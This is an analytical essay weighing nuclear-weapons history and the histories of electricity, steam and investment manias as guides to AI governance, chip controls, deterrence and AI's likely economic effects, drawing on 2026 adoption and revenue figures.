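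People often skip the second step for the past event. For example, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that Manhattan Project scientists feared the first bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and that the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. It proposes that AI developers stay near that threshold. But the figure comes from an interview with Compton published in 1959, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, later disputed that account. The paper also places the fear after Germany's defeat, though physicists were already discussing it in 1942. A strict threshold for AI may still be a good idea, but the Manhattan Project is a doubtful precedent for it.

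### Forty-three works on AI and nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that they address four problems. Some works study the early years of nuclear technology, when scientists and governments first tried to control it. Others study strategy between rival states, and a third group studies treaties and international bodies. The newest group concerns domestic safety rules and borrows mainly from nuclear power regulation, which requires an operator to show that risks stay below a set level. The "nuclear analogy" is therefore several comparisons, and a good argument for one may not apply to another.

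Hatz argues that many works comparing AI to nuclear weapons do not need the two to be closely similar. This is a reply to the usual objection that they are too different to compare. Some of these works borrow vocabulary, such as deterrence, to help describe how the two situations differ. Others use nuclear history as a warning about what won't work. Still others cite the radical plans of the 1940s to show that governments can take such ideas seriously.

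Her reply works well for vocabulary and for widening the range of ideas, but it is less convincing for warnings. A policy's failure in 1946 is a reason to expect failure now only if the cause is still present, so a warning depends on similarity in at least that respect. Hatz also left out works that made no recommendations for AI or didn't engage closely enough with a nuclear case. That is reasonable for a review of lessons, but it means most authors in her sample had already decided the comparison was worth making.

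### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, more than five years before anyone knew that uranium atoms could split. People sometimes cite him as proof that a far-sighted scientist can reduce the danger from a new technology by keeping results secret. Katja Grace checked the story for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Szilard secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934, perhaps to hide it or to bring it to the military's attention, but the patent did not achieve either aim.

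Leo Szilard had some success persuading other physicists to withhold results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused. MIRI concludes that Joliot-Curie's paper caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. The chronology in Ord (2022), *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, suggests that this is too strong. After the splitting of uranium became public in January 1939, Joliot-Curie, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. German officials held a secret meeting on the subject seven days after Joliot-Curie's second article, so he may have hastened their project, but somebody else would probably have published soon.

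The best case for Szilard's secrecy is graphite. He persuaded Fermi not to publish evidence that it worked well in a reactor, where it slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Szilard's secrecy may have kept them from finding their mistake, although Ord notes that Soviet physicists published a correct measurement in an American journal in 1940, which the Germans seem not to have noticed. Grace concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered because the project was far behind for other reasons.

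Secrecy can contain a technology only if few people know the result and rivals cannot find it for themselves. Neither condition holds well for AI. OpenAI did not publish how it trained its reasoning model o1, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months later. This is only one case, but it is evidence against the idea that a lab can contain a method by not publishing it.

The letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard arranged with Einstein in 1939 is also a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. It led to a government committee, but that doesn't appear to have caused the later acceleration. Ord puts American spending at about $15 million over the three years before the project got serious backing in September 1942, and at more than a hundred times that over the next three. He gives much of the credit for the change to British research and to the two physicists who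 pressed its findings on Washington. A letter warning a government about AI might likewise lead to a committee but little further action.

### Leaks and the value of a lead

Ord argues from the history of Soviet spying that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, important ideas would reach rivals between two months and two years after a breakthrough. He concludes that safety research has to go on alongside development, because a lab that built powerful AI first would have almost no lead to use for making the system safe.

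The evidence for leaks is strong. One spy passed on 237 summaries of secret research papers in 1943, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. But the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949, so by Ord's own dates the United States kept a four-year lead despite some of the most successful spying in history. Even with the stolen documents, the Soviet Union still needed uranium, reactors and a great deal of engineering.

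This difference strengthens Ord's conclusion about AI. A thief who copied a model's weights would have the finished product and would need only enough chips to run it. Rivals also catch up without stealing anything, as DeepSeek's model suggests. The history of the bomb mainly shows that strict security can fail. Ord is probably right that safety research can't wait, but the best evidence for that comes from the AI industry's own record.

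Ord also observes that the most valuable secret about the bomb was that it could be built at all, and this observation applies better to AI. Governments hesitated to spend a fortune on something that might not work, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima showed that the bomb did. Something similar seems to happen in AI, where a lab can help competitors by showing them what is possible, even if it withholds its method. Anthropic, for example, reportedly moved researchers onto reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's results.

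Withholding information can also reveal it. Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when well-known physicists stopped publishing. They also compared two editions of the Smyth Report, noticed a deleted sentence about a fault in reactors, and inferred that the fault mattered. AI companies might similarly reveal a technical priority by editing a public document, though everyone already knows roughly what they are building.

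The bomb's history is less useful for judging whether delay helps. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb*, a LessWrong post, argues that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, probably in several countries at once, and that pausing AI would similarly make little difference in the long run. Nobody can check this directly. If, as Ord thinks, the American success persuaded other governments to commit to building a bomb, they might have waited much longer without it.

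People also cite the bomb to argue that a country in a race must win it. The physicists who urged the United States to build the bomb feared that Germany would build it first. Germany had given up on an all-out effort in 1942, and Ord is puzzled that the Allies did so little spying on its programme before the invasion of France. For most of the war, the Allies only presumed that the race was close. Outsiders can test rivals' released AI models, which gives them better evidence than the Allies had, but they still have to guess about unreleased ones.

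### The Baruch Plan and international control

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up to an international authority. Under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, designed by an American committee, the authority would own every uranium mine and run every plant that could help make a weapon. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the plan as relying on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, added swift penalties that no country could veto. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium before the United States gave up anything. The Soviet Union proposed instead to destroy all bombs within three months. That December the American plan won ten votes, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

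The failure of the Baruch Plan is poor evidence that a treaty will fail if it locks in one country's lead, though commentators on AI often draw that conclusion and it may be true. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the plan's failure was overdetermined, meaning it had more causes than it needed. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and opposed inspections, many American officials wanted to keep theirs, and the United States and the Soviet Union were quarrelling over Europe. A fairer plan would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case with thinner evidence on the Soviet side, so they draw lessons more from how people behaved along the way than from the result.

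To be sure that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb, the United States would have needed inspection access that Stalin regarded as a threat in itself. Inspecting AI development would cause a similar problem, because an inspector who can see exactly what a data centre is training may also learn the lab's methods or get near its weights. The order of the steps in an agreement also matters. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to show its only two cards, its uranium and its scientific progress, before the United States had decided whether to keep playing. An AI agreement that started with one country opening its data centres would invite the same complaint.

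The episode also shows that governments can seriously consider very ambitious controls, though one example is not enough to establish how often they do. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the governments' willingness in this case to the spectacular effect of the bomb and the sense of crisis after a terrible war. AI has had no event comparable to Hiroshima, so supporters of an international authority should not assume that governments will be as receptive.

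### Uranium and computing power

AI chips are an obvious counterpart to uranium. Sastry and colleagues, whose 2024 argument Hatz summarises, propose regulating AI through computing hardware because chips are physical and a few companies dominate their supply, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise want governments to track advanced chips as they once tracked uranium.

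The history of uranium is less encouraging than these proposals suggest. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. General Groves thought that the Soviet Union would need a "revolution in extraction techniques" to use its own ore, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. Ord points out that low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control for long, and that captured German uranium brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year. After the war, small teams also built working gas centrifuges, which separate bomb-grade uranium about 50 times as efficiently as the wartime methods. Control of the ore probably slowed the Soviet Union down, but it did not stop the country from building a bomb.

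Much the same could happen with chips. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, but DeepSeek still built R1. It used H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first version of the rules, so the case shows the weakness of those rules more than of chip controls in general. Better training methods have an effect similar to the centrifuge's because they let a developer do more with the same hardware.

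The analogy is weakest on thresholds. Physics sets the minimum amount of fissile material a bomb needs; the Hiroshima bomb used 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. Nobody knows of an amount of training compute below which a model is harmless. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is an administrative choice, and legislators may have to lower it as methods improve. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge two other limits of the analogy, that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive and that nothing in the nuclear world corresponds to releasing a trained model's weights.

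Similar problems affect the popular proposal for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Inspectors can account for nuclear material by weight but can't do the same for software. Hatz cites a more hopeful 2023 study of arms control by Baker, who argues that checking an AI treaty could be about as hard as checking the nuclear treaties that worked, provided that inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance.

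### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that rival states can already deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. It calls this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAD, neither side launches its missiles because the other could still destroy it in return. Similarly, a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to wreck the project, first by hacking it or bribing insiders and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres.

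MAIM is less like MAD than its name suggests. MAD discourages a state from using a weapon by threatening retaliation, while MAIM would discourage a state from finishing one by threatening to attack first. Its closest precedents are therefore attempts to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and the record there is mixed. The Allies repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany, and the Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iranian centrifuges. But the United States did not attack the Soviet programme before 1949, and in the early 1960s it considered crippling China's but did not. In these last two cases, which are the most like a contest between great powers over AI, the threatened state let its rival finish, which counts against the claim that MAIM is "the default regime".

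MAD also had a natural stopping point. Once a country could survive an attack and still destroy its enemy, more warheads added little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious equivalent for AI, where each advance might always bring a further advantage. If so, each side would always have a reason to keep developing it.

Another difficulty is that secret sabotage may not deter. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to give hackers cover, but a lab that mistakes an attack for a software fault has no reason to feel deterred. They want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge and the steps of escalation to be clear. That would help, but it is hard to reconcile with the advantages of hiding an attack. They argue more convincingly for the narrower claim that large data centres are easy to see and hard to defend, so a government planning a crash programme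 should expect rivals to notice and perhaps to interfere.

### Comparing the money

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the Manhattan Project "consumed 0.4% of the U.S. GDP", where GDP is a country's total output in a year. They don't say that this was the share in its most expensive year. Ord puts the cost of the whole American programme, from 1939 to August 1945, at $1.83 billion, with 51% of it falling in 1944. American output that year was about $224 billion:

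0.51 × $1.83 billion ÷ $224 billion ≈ 0.4%

The entire programme cost about 0.75% of one year's output on Ord's figures, or 0.8% on this figure. Earlier in his paper, Ord puts peak spending at about 0.05% of output, roughly an eighth of the correct share, so the later, more detailed section is the better one to cite.

For 2026, companies' spending plans are a convenient measure. Early in the year, Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending, Alphabet (Google's parent) $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. The midpoints add up to $505 billion. With American output at roughly $32 trillion, the share is

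$505 billion ÷ $32 trillion ≈ 1.6%

That is about four times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, but at its late-2025 pace it would add about $150 billion and raise the figure to 2%. These were forecasts, which companies often revise during the year.

Some of this money goes to Amazon's warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and buildings outside the United States, so the AI share is smaller. But the total leaves out other data centre builders and most researchers' pay. Adding the labs' own spending would count some money twice, because the labs rent many of their computers from these companies.

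The comparison is also between a whole industry and a single project. OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 were about 0.1% of American output, or a quarter of the Manhattan Project's peak share. The answer therefore depends on whether "the AI effort" means the industry or one lab.

Spending as a share of economic output also doesn't measure a project's difficulty or urgency. By Ord's estimate, the bomb cost the equivalent of nine days of American war spending, and scientific work made up only 8% of its budget, although the supply of good scientists was one of its tightest limits. The Manhattan Project had one customer and one deadline, whereas AI companies expect to earn their money back and will use much of their equipment to answer users' questions, not train new models. In 2024 a US congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people, but the spending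 figures cast doubt on this use of the analogy. Money is not the obvious shortage, so the case for such a project has to rest on other advantages Groves had, such as central control and priority access to scarce supplies.

### Four differences that critics raise

Private companies are building frontier AI, while governments paid for the bomb and decided how to use it. Defenders of the analogy can reply that governments may take a larger part as AI becomes more important to their security. Companies did build and run the Manhattan Project's plants, but they worked under contract to the army, which could tell them to stop. A plan for AI that relies on a president giving the same order would first need a law granting that power.

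Unlike a bomb, a stolen set of weights can also be copied and run on many machines at once. Advocates of chip controls answer that each copy needs hardware, so limiting chips would still limit the number of copies. This is a good reply for the largest models but not for small ones, which run on ordinary computers.

Critics also point out that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses in almost every industry. Defenders answer that nuclear technology had civilian uses too. In 1946 many people expected cheap electricity and new medicines from it, and the Acheson–Lilienthal plan left peaceful research and power stations to individual countries. But those benefits were still mostly hopes, so strict controls would have disrupted little. Businesses already depend on AI and would resist controls that could cut them off.

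Finally, AI has no single test of success. The explosion in New Mexico in July 1945 proved that the bomb worked, but no comparable moment will show that an AI system has become dangerous, or even as capable as a person. Nuclear progress also came in stages, including the first reactor in 1942 and the US test of a hydrogen bomb in 1952, but outsiders could recognise each stage when it happened. Researchers still disagree about what a given AI test result means, which makes it hard to write a treaty that takes effect at a particular level of ability.

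Hatz's general reply is that noticing such differences is useful because they show which nuclear policies to avoid copying. That is a fair reason to study the bomb, but it doesn't justify a proposal that depends on one of the missing conditions.

### Which inferences survive

| Inference from nuclear history | Standing for AI | What would change this judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that something works speeds up rivals | Survives | Lab files showing that rivals' plans rarely changed after a breakthrough |
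| Inspections that reassure one side can expose the other | Survives | A proven way to check a training run without revealing methods or weights |
| Controlling a scarce input buys time | Survives in a weak form | Developers without advanced chips keeping up for several years |
| Governments may consider radical controls in a crisis | Survives as a possibility | Repeated AI disasters that produce no such proposals |
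| Safety work can't wait, because leads are short | Sound, but AI's own record is better evidence | A lab keeping a lead of several years |
| Rivals will sabotage a bid for dominance | Unproven | A great power disabling another's project, or knowingly letting it finish |
| Scientists can contain a technology by keeping quiet | Mostly fails | An important method that rivals look for and can't find for years |

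The inferences that hold up are mostly about how governments and competitors behave when they are unsure of one another, and they depend little on the technology itself. The weaker inferences require a physical or political condition that AI lacks, or that nobody has shown it to have.

Historians can also test the parallels that hold up against the labs' records. For instance, if a demonstration speeds up rivals, staff lists and compute budgets at Google and Anthropic should show people and chips moving to reasoning models in the weeks after OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. If the two labs had already planned those moves that summer, the parallel with Hiroshima would be much weaker.

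## Electricity, steam and investment manias as guides to AI's economic effects

The nuclear analogies are mostly about how governments behave. To judge what AI will do to output, profits and jobs, people usually turn to electricity and steam, two general-purpose technologies that kept improving and changed many industries. They usually infer that AI will take decades to raise productivity much, however fast the models improve. Productivity is output relative to the labour, or the labour and capital together, used to produce it. An employer who believed this inference would retrain staff gradually, while one who didn't might stop hiring.

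### The dynamo

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. A few years later Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, replied in his essay *Computer and Dynamo* that something similar had happened with the dynamo, a machine that turns motion into electric current. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But according to History News Network's summary of David's argument, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

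A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through a system of shafts and belts. Builders stacked the floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. The first owners to electrify replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. This saved some energy but left the work arranged as before. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then spread the machines over a single floor in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Devine (1983) concluded in *From Shafts to Wires* that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output factories got from the same capital and labour.

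David blamed factory owners' slow switch to electricity on the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants", a passage quoted in *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT*. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, another summary of his work, adds that only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899.

| Year | Power for machinery in American factories | Source |
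|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Electric motors under 5% | *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* |
| About 1900 | Steam engines about 80% | Devine |
| 1920 | Electricity ahead of steam | Devine |
| 1929 | Electric motors about 78% | Devine |

Productivity followed a similar path. For about three decades, American manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital used, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, and the exception, transport equipment, had already grown unusually fast in the previous decade. David also found that the acceleration was related to how many motors an industry had installed.

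This is good evidence for a long delay and fairly good evidence that redesigning factories ended it. But immigration also fell and wages rose in the 1920s, which gave owners another reason to reorganise their factories. David warned that the comparison between computers and dynamos had many limits if taken literally.

### Steam

Steam took even longer. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much it added to the growth of British output per worker. For stationary engines, the kind that drove mills and mine pumps, he added two effects:

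contribution = (engines' share of national income × growth of steam power per worker) + yearly saving from cheaper steam power

Between 1870 and 1910, income from steam engines was about 2.2% of national income, and steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of 0.09 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker. Power also became cheaper, and by 1910 the savings equalled 1.84% of national output. Spread over forty years, these savings add 0.05 points a year, for a total of 0.14. Crafts made similar estimates for railways.

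| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but most of the industrial revolution was over before steam had much effect on growth. In 1830 steam supplied only as much power as water did, and steam engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power. Crafts puts the lag at about 80 years, compared with 40 for electricity. In the version he published in 2004, he writes that steam's effect on growth peaked about a hundred years after Watt's invention. The two figures are compatible because the peak period lasted from 1850 to 1870.

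Steam's contribution was small compared with that of computers and communications equipment, which added 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in the United States between 1974 and 1990, the period of Solow's joke. But British output per worker grew by only about 1.15% a year between 1831 and 1873, on Crafts's figures, so steam at its peak still accounted for roughly a third of the growth.

Crafts's estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as better engines allowing factories to cluster in cities. He thinks most of these came after 1850, so including them would make steam's effect larger but no earlier. The method also can't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, because investors would have put the money they spent on steam into something else.

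Steam and electricity were slow to affect the economy for different reasons. David argues that good electric motors were available long before factories made proper use of them, while Crafts argues that steam was held back mainly by the engine itself. Early steam engines burned so much coal that water power was often cheaper, and mills could not use high-pressure steam economically until a better boiler arrived in the 1840s. Someone who predicts a long lag for AI therefore has to say which cause they expect to recur.

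### "Normal technology"

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the cause David described to apply to AI too. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they write that transformative effects will come "on the timescale of decades". They distinguish four stages, each with its own speed limit: invention (new methods, such as language models), innovation (products built on the methods), adoption (the decision to use a product) and diffusion (its spread through the economy as people and organisations adapt). They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor.

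*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up published that September, argues that impacts will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against its thesis. It also warns that "deployment is not diffusion", because a company can offer a feature to hundreds of millions of people who then don't use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT got reasoning models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Similarly, a survey found that most American doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

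The ChatGPT example is weaker than it looks. The same guide reports that use of the reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing a model automatically. The obstacle was having to pick a model from a menu, and OpenAI removed it with one product update. The figures for doctors fit the argument better, because liability, professional rules and habit don't change with a new release.

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) use the history of electricity to argue that a general-purpose technology affects military power through many uses at once and through the productivity of the industries that supply the armed forces, but only after a long delay. Armed forces used electricity for searchlights, telegraphs, radio and a system for firing a ship's guns together, which about half the British battle fleet had by 1914. Ding and Dafoe also argue that such technologies favour countries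 with a strong civilian industry. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but its electrical industry was weak, and its output of electricity per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

Ding and Dafoe infer that studies of autonomous weapons miss most of AI's likely effect, and that a sudden change in the balance of power is less likely than many writers suppose. Their argument about Russia may not fully apply to AI, because a country with no AI industry can download a capable model, while power stations had to be physically built. The country would still need chips and engineers to make much use of the model.

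### Why the lag might not recur

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) sorts inventions into three kinds. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it. The dynamo led to further inventions, so its effect lasted longer. The microscope made research more productive. The paper finds that generative AI has the characteristics of both a dynamo and a microscope.

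The main argument against a long lag is that AI can do some of the redesign work that a dynamo couldn't, such as connecting a company's old databases, drafting new procedures or teaching staff to use them. It can also speed up its own development, and agents already do a good deal of the research at leading labs. If the lag consists mostly of design work, a technology that does design work should shorten it. Baily and colleagues stop short of this conclusion. They note that integrating revolutionary technologies has historically taken a long time, and they leave open how fast it will happen with AI.

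In a stronger version of the argument, organisations would not need to be redesigned. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will come to do everything a person can do, including managing other AIs. If AI can't yet do a task well enough, a company can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings. An AI that could take over an entire job would fit into the existing organisation, much as a new employee does. A LessWrong post, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that benchmarks can mislead and that organisations adapt slowly, but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier inventions.

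Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the remaining obstacles are outside the technology, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Their example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century equipment even though everybody can see the drawbacks. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

The disagreement is largely about how much of the delay comes from work that a very capable employee could do, and how much from the need for permission, agreement or physical replacement. David's history supports both sides. A brilliant engineer in 1900 could have designed the single-storey factory but would still have had to persuade an owner to abandon a building that made money. Offices have less to demolish, though, and new companies have nothing. If the opponents are right, companies founded since 2023 should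 pull ahead of older competitors within a few years.

### What the 2026 figures support

The evidence so far includes the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, which Fortune reported in December 2026, and Gallup's survey of employees, published in November. McKinsey asked companies about profits for *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, and Epoch AI estimated in September how fast the cost of AI was falling. In October, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

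| Measure | Result | Source | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses using AI | A quarter, but over 60% in computing and publishing | Fortune | Slow diffusion, weakly |
| US employees using AI at work | 16% daily, 53% at least a few times a year | Gallup | Slow diffusion |
| Companies reporting any effect on operating profit | 37%, unchanged | McKinsey | Slow diffusion |
| Cost of reaching a given test score | Falling about 13-fold a year | Epoch AI | The opponents, and a clear break with steam |
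| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 94% by September, against Todd's forecast of 32% for December | Todd | The opponents, on capability only |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $100 billion by July, against a superforecaster estimate of $90 billion for December | Todd | The opponents, in part |
| Effect on GDP and employment | No large effect yet | Todd | Neither |

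McKinsey's figure is the best support for Narayanan and Kapoor, because it stayed flat while the models improved enormously. This is what one would expect if companies were adopting AI the way factories first adopted electric motors, by putting them where the steam engines had been. But the 37% is a share of companies, so it could stay constant while the gains at those companies grew. Baily and colleagues cite an earlier McKinsey finding that more than 80% of companies using generative AI saw no tangible effect on their earnings. The earlier question was apparently narrower, so the two figures don't show that the share benefiting had doubled by 2026, and McKinsey itself found no change.

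The adoption figures are harder to interpret because they measure different things. A quarter of businesses used AI within four years of ChatGPT's launch. That looks fast beside electric motors, which supplied less than 5% of factory power almost two decades after the first generating stations. But American census takers counted the horsepower in each factory, so David could see how much of the work electricity did. A business that "uses AI" may have rebuilt its whole operation or may have one clerk who drafts letters with a chatbot. Narayanan prefers to measure the share of working hours in which people use AI, and stressed in slides for a World Bank conference that this share is small. Todd gives a similar figure: people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%. Nobody yet publishes a measure of AI's work as concrete as horsepower, and without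 one, later historians will struggle to repeat David's analysis.

Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, looked at everyday use and reached the same conclusion as Narayanan and Kapoor. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, remarks for a historians' conference in November 2026, he described people as taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". That fairly describes how most people use chatbots, but it is a poor guide to the labs, where adoption has gone much further.

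AI differs most clearly from steam in how fast its cost has fallen. In money terms, the cost of a year's supply of one steam horsepower fell from £33.50 in 1760 to £4 in 1910, or about eightfold in 150 years. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of achieving a given AI test score falls by more than that in a single year. Steam spread slowly because engines were too expensive for most users. Expense will probably not hold AI back for long, though the obstacle that held electricity back still may.

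Crafts's method gives a rough idea of what is at stake. The two labs' revenue of $100 billion equals about 0.3% of American output, although some of it comes from customers abroad. If useful work had become cheaper as quickly as test scores, AI's contribution to American growth would be about

0.3% × ln(13) ≈ 0.8 percentage points a year

where the natural logarithm, ln, converts a 13-fold fall into a growth rate. That is twice steam's contribution at its peak, and over several years it should be hard to miss. Either a cheaper test answer is not yet a cheaper piece of useful work, or the official statistics don't count the improvement. The first explanation fits McKinsey's figure. The second is also possible, because statisticians have long had trouble adjusting for the quality of computers, and Crafts found that the choice of adjustment noticeably changes estimates of their effect.

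The absence of a large effect on GDP or jobs in 2026 can't help to choose between AI bulls and sceptics, because both predicted it. Todd, for example, argued in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, but he also expected most of the economy to "continue pretty much as normal for a while".

Revenue is more informative, because customers had to decide AI was worth paying for. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. But sales are only an early sign of productivity, as in the 1890s, when factories paid for electric motors that brought them little benefit. Todd's revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion for the leading labs, may prove too high.

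On capability, Todd's evidence is strong for mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Less than two years later, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems. "Almost everyone" is an exaggeration for other tests and earlier dates. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Forecasts for three other tests were also fairly close, but the forecast for Cybench, a hacking test, was 20 points too low. The respondents presumably followed AI more closely than most people. Todd attributes many of his own early errors to uncertainty over whether the faster progress that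 began in 2024 would last.

These figures suggest that the dynamo is a better guide than steam to the next few years, because AI is improving quickly but its users are not improving as quickly. The figures can't show whether the delay will last decades. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would look much weaker if profits and output per worker began to rise quickly across ordinary companies before 2030. The opposing case would look weaker if AI had been able to do most office tasks for several years and the share of companies reporting an effect on profits had still hardly changed.

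### Railways, the dot-com boom and a possible crash

A technology can be important even if investors are wrong about its profits. In the mid-1840s the British public bought shares in far more railways than the country needed. Share prices peaked in 1845 and had fallen by about two-thirds by 1850. But Crafts estimates that railways added more to growth in the twenty years after the crash than in the twenty years before. Almost all of their contribution before 1850 came from the amount of new capital, while more than half of it afterwards came from running the railways more efficiently. By the mid-1870s trains were covering more than three times the distance they had in the early 1850s.

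The dot-com boom ended similarly. The Nasdaq index, which consists largely of technology shares, lost almost 80% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, and many internet companies closed. People kept using the internet, much of it over fibre-optic cable that telecommunications companies had laid during the boom and could not pay for.

In late November 2026, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the financial system, Reuters reported. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a lab that spends the money on the chip maker's products. The sale is real, but it isn't independent evidence of demand for the chips. Anyone who adds up such sales to measure demand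 for AI makes the same mistake as a historian who treats several witnesses as independent when they all rely on one source.

A crash would show that investors had expected profits too soon, paid too much or borrowed too heavily, not that AI was useless. High share prices in 2026 likewise don't show that AI will transform the economy. But a crash could slow AI development, because training frontier models depends on money from investors and lenders. The AI boom might also leave less behind than the railway mania did. Victorian embankments and tunnels are still in use, while an AI chip loses much of its value within a few years, though the buildings and power connections would last longer.

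### Choosing cases with hindsight

Lists of general-purpose technologies include electricity and steam because they succeeded in changing the world. Baily and colleagues reproduce a list of 16 such technologies, from the domestication of plants to the internet, and it includes no failures. Ding and Dafoe chose electricity for their case study because scholars unanimously regard it as a general-purpose technology and because people already compare AI with it. That choice makes sense for studying how such a technology spreads, but it can't establish that AI is one, and Ding and Dafoe say only that this is plausible.

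People rarely compare AI with technologies that disappointed their supporters. In the 1950s many experts expected nuclear power to make electricity almost free. AT&T began selling a video telephone service in 1970 and soon abandoned it. Supersonic airliners carried passengers for less than thirty years. Like the dynamo, all three had impressive engineering and slow early adoption.

The dynamo shows that a technology can succeed after a slow start, but a slow start doesn't make success more likely. This weakens a common use of David's essay, which is to reassure investors that poor results now are a sign of large gains later. Suppose experts have hailed 20 inventions as the next electricity, four eventually deserved it, and all 20 did little for productivity in their first ten years. An observer couldn't use the small early effect to identify the four, and each invention's chance of success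 would still be one in five.

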